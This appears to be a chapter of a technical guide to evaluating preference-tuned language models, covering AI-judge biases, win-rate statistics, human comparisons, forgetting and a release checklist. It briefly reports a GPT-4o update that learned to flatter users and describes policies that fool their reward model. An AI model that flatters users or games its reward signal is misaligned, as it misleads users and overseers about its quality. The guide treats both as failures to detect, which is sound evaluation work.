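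Falling entropy alone is therefore not a failure. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents, diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. It then restores the weights and optimiser state from before the collapse and continues with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus (a reward for unpredictability). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a fixed entropy coefficient isn't enough to prevent collapse. For chat, raising β is probably the safer first step, because it pulls the policy back towards the variety of the SFT checkpoint, whereas an entropy bonus rewards any unpredictable text.

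If reward and KL are both flat, the policy isn't moving, so the learning rate is probably too low or β too high. If reward is flat while KL rises, the policy is moving without improving, which suggests noisy scores, too little spread among the scores for each prompt, or a sign error in the advantages. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image generators, describes a falling average spread as an early warning that appears before many groups reach zero spread.

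### What AI judges get wrong

Position bias is the easiest to handle. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites several studies in which reordering the answers changed the judge's choice. The team can use the same two-order judging as earlier and count a pair as a tie if the verdict reverses when the answers are swapped.

Length bias is harder to remove. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of LLM judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, though this doesn't show that judges prefer longer answers. One correction is to fit the probability of a win as $\sigma(a + b\,\Delta\ell)$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length,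 and report $\sigma(a)$, the win rate at equal length. A policy that wins 62% of comparisons may have $a = 0.2$, which gives a win rate of only 55% at equal length.

The self-preference described earlier extends beyond a judge's own text. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), studies have found that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to more predictable text. Preference training often makes text more predictable, so the policy's scores may rise even if its responses are no better. The judge should also come from a different family than the model that wrote the chosen responses.

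According to the psychometric study, swapping the order of the responses or averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. A team can test for such a bias using the method from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, which measures bias only on pairs the judge first got right. For example, the team could take 100 such pairs, pad the worse response with sentences that add no information, and count how often the verdict changes.

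### Why the judge must differ from the reward model

A judge that shares the reward model's errors can miss overoptimisation. Suppose further training lowers true quality by 0.3 but raises the reward model's error by 1.0, so the proxy reward rises by 0.7. A judge that shares 70% of that error would score the change as an improvement of 0.4, while an independent judge would score it as a decline of 0.3.

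The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used those ratings in its A/B tests. Offline evaluations missed the resulting flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because the A/B results were good. OpenAI then withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised wider evaluations and more user testing before deployment. A more direct test for flattery is to ask the same 200 factual questions with and without a false opinion from the user, then count how often the answer changes to agree with that opinion.

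### How many comparisons a win rate needs

With $n$ independent comparisons and a true win rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 500$, this is 1.96 × 0.0224, or about 4.4 percentage points.

| Comparisons | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error (points) | 9.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't double $n$, because both verdicts concern the same two responses. If the true win rate is 55%, a test of 500 comparisons will show a win rate significantly above 50% only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 780 comparisons.

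Comparing two checkpoints directly is a better way to choose between them than comparing their win rates against the SFT checkpoint. If they win 60% and 55% of 500 comparisons each against it, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the second, and the margin of error over 500 such comparisons is 4.4 points.

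### When people should judge, and how

AI judges are good enough for choosing among checkpoints. People should judge the final model, any case where the AI judge and the reward model disagree, and any project whose goal is unusual, such as matching a company's tone. A blind comparison with the SFT checkpoint works as follows:

1. Draw 500 prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint, in roughly the proportions that real users would send.
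2. Generate one response from each model with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit, using the settings planned for release.
3. Randomise which response appears first for each prompt, remove anything that identifies the model, and allow ties. Where possible, use annotators who did not label the training pairs.
4. Fix the number of comparisons and the pass mark in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false success more likely.
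5. Count each tie as half a win. If people prefer the policy 240 times and the SFT checkpoint 170 times, with 90 ties, the score is 57% with a margin of 3.9 points.

At the $5 per judgement assumed earlier, this costs $2,500. Results for a category with 100 prompts have a margin of error of about 10 points, so they reveal only large differences.

### Loss of earlier abilities

After training, the team should rerun the tests it ran on the SFT checkpoint, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The tests should cover knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction-following, safety and every output format the product depends on. Kim and colleagues define forgetting as the average benchmark score before training minus the average afterwards. Losses at 7B and 8B have usually been a few points. In their experiments, DPO on all the helpfulness pairs lowered the average by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1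 8B and 2.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B finished about two points below its SFT checkpoint in factual recall and safety.

Fine-tuning without preference training can also cause small benchmark losses. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tuned models on value surveys, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 2.0 on GSM8K.

An average can hide a serious loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term to retain abilities. Over eight seeds, the model lost 0.55 points on an extraction task, 3.52 on producing JSON and 30.16 on a routing task. Without the routing task, the average loss would have been only about two points. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), Mistral 7B's GSM8K score peaked at β = 0.02 while the model did badly on separate logic tests. Those are older models,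 but the result is a good reason to include some tests that nobody used for tuning.

Other apparent losses are noise. Lambert's RLHF Book gives standard deviations from repeated tests of the same models during the Olmo 3 project: 1.48 points for GPQA, a science benchmark, 0.88 for IFEval and 0.22 for MMLU. The difference between two single test scores has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so a drop of less than about 4 points on GPQA may be noise, while a drop of 1 point on MMLU is probably real. If the score on a normally stable test like MMLU falls by 10 to 20 points, Lambert suspects a broken setup. Training data that contains test questions can also hide a loss. The Tülu 3 team found questions from TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback.

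Several remedies are available if the loss is real:

- **Average the weights.** The new weights are $\alpha\theta_{\text{policy}} + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{SFT}}$. Testing α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 needs no further training, only about 5 GPU-hours of benchmarks for each. Lambert calls merging strong and simple but says clear best practices don't exist yet. The merged model needs its own win-rate test.
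- **Mix in SFT data.** InstructGPT added the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text to its reinforcement learning objective to repair lost benchmark scores. A team can do the same with SFT examples of the damaged skill, starting at perhaps 10% of each batch.
- **Use fresh responses.** In experiments that Lambert describes, training on the policy's own samples fully explained why reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT.
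- **Move less.** An earlier checkpoint has a lower KL divergence, and selecting pairs, as described earlier, can also reduce the loss.

Alignment training doesn't have to reduce ability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of a training mixture with alignment-focused data, and the model matched or beat a baseline with equal compute on every capability test, scoring 76.2% against 71.5% on GPQA. The alignment data was a small part of a broad mixture, so this result is weak evidence about a run that trains only on preferences.

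### The release check

These minimums are judgements, and a team should adjust them before seeing the results:

| Check | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Blind human comparison with the SFT checkpoint | The whole 95% interval is above 50% |
| Independent AI judge, at equal length | Above 50% by more than the margin of error |
| KL divergence | Within the budget |
| Each ability the product needs | No confirmed loss above 2 points |
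| Harmful requests answered, harmless ones refused | Neither rate is more than 2 points above the SFT checkpoint's |
| Agreement with false opinions | No confirmed increase |
| Looping or cut-off responses | Below 1% of 1,000 |
| Second training seed | Passes the same automatic checks |

No model will score best on every evaluation. According to Lambert, Olmo 3's developers chose a final checkpoint with better mathematics, code and reasoning scores over checkpoints that AI judges rated highest on chat. A team can make a similar trade if it has decided beforehand which results it can give up.

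The pattern of failures shows where to return:

- **To the data**, if new annotators agree with one another but not with the training labels, or if flattery, refusals or lost abilities appear at every checkpoint.
- **To the reward model**, if the proxy reward rises from the start but people see no improvement even at low KL. New pairs should come from the policy that fooled it.
- **To the KL budget**, if an earlier checkpoint passes and the final one fails. The earlier checkpoint may be ready to release once it passes a human comparison on new prompts.
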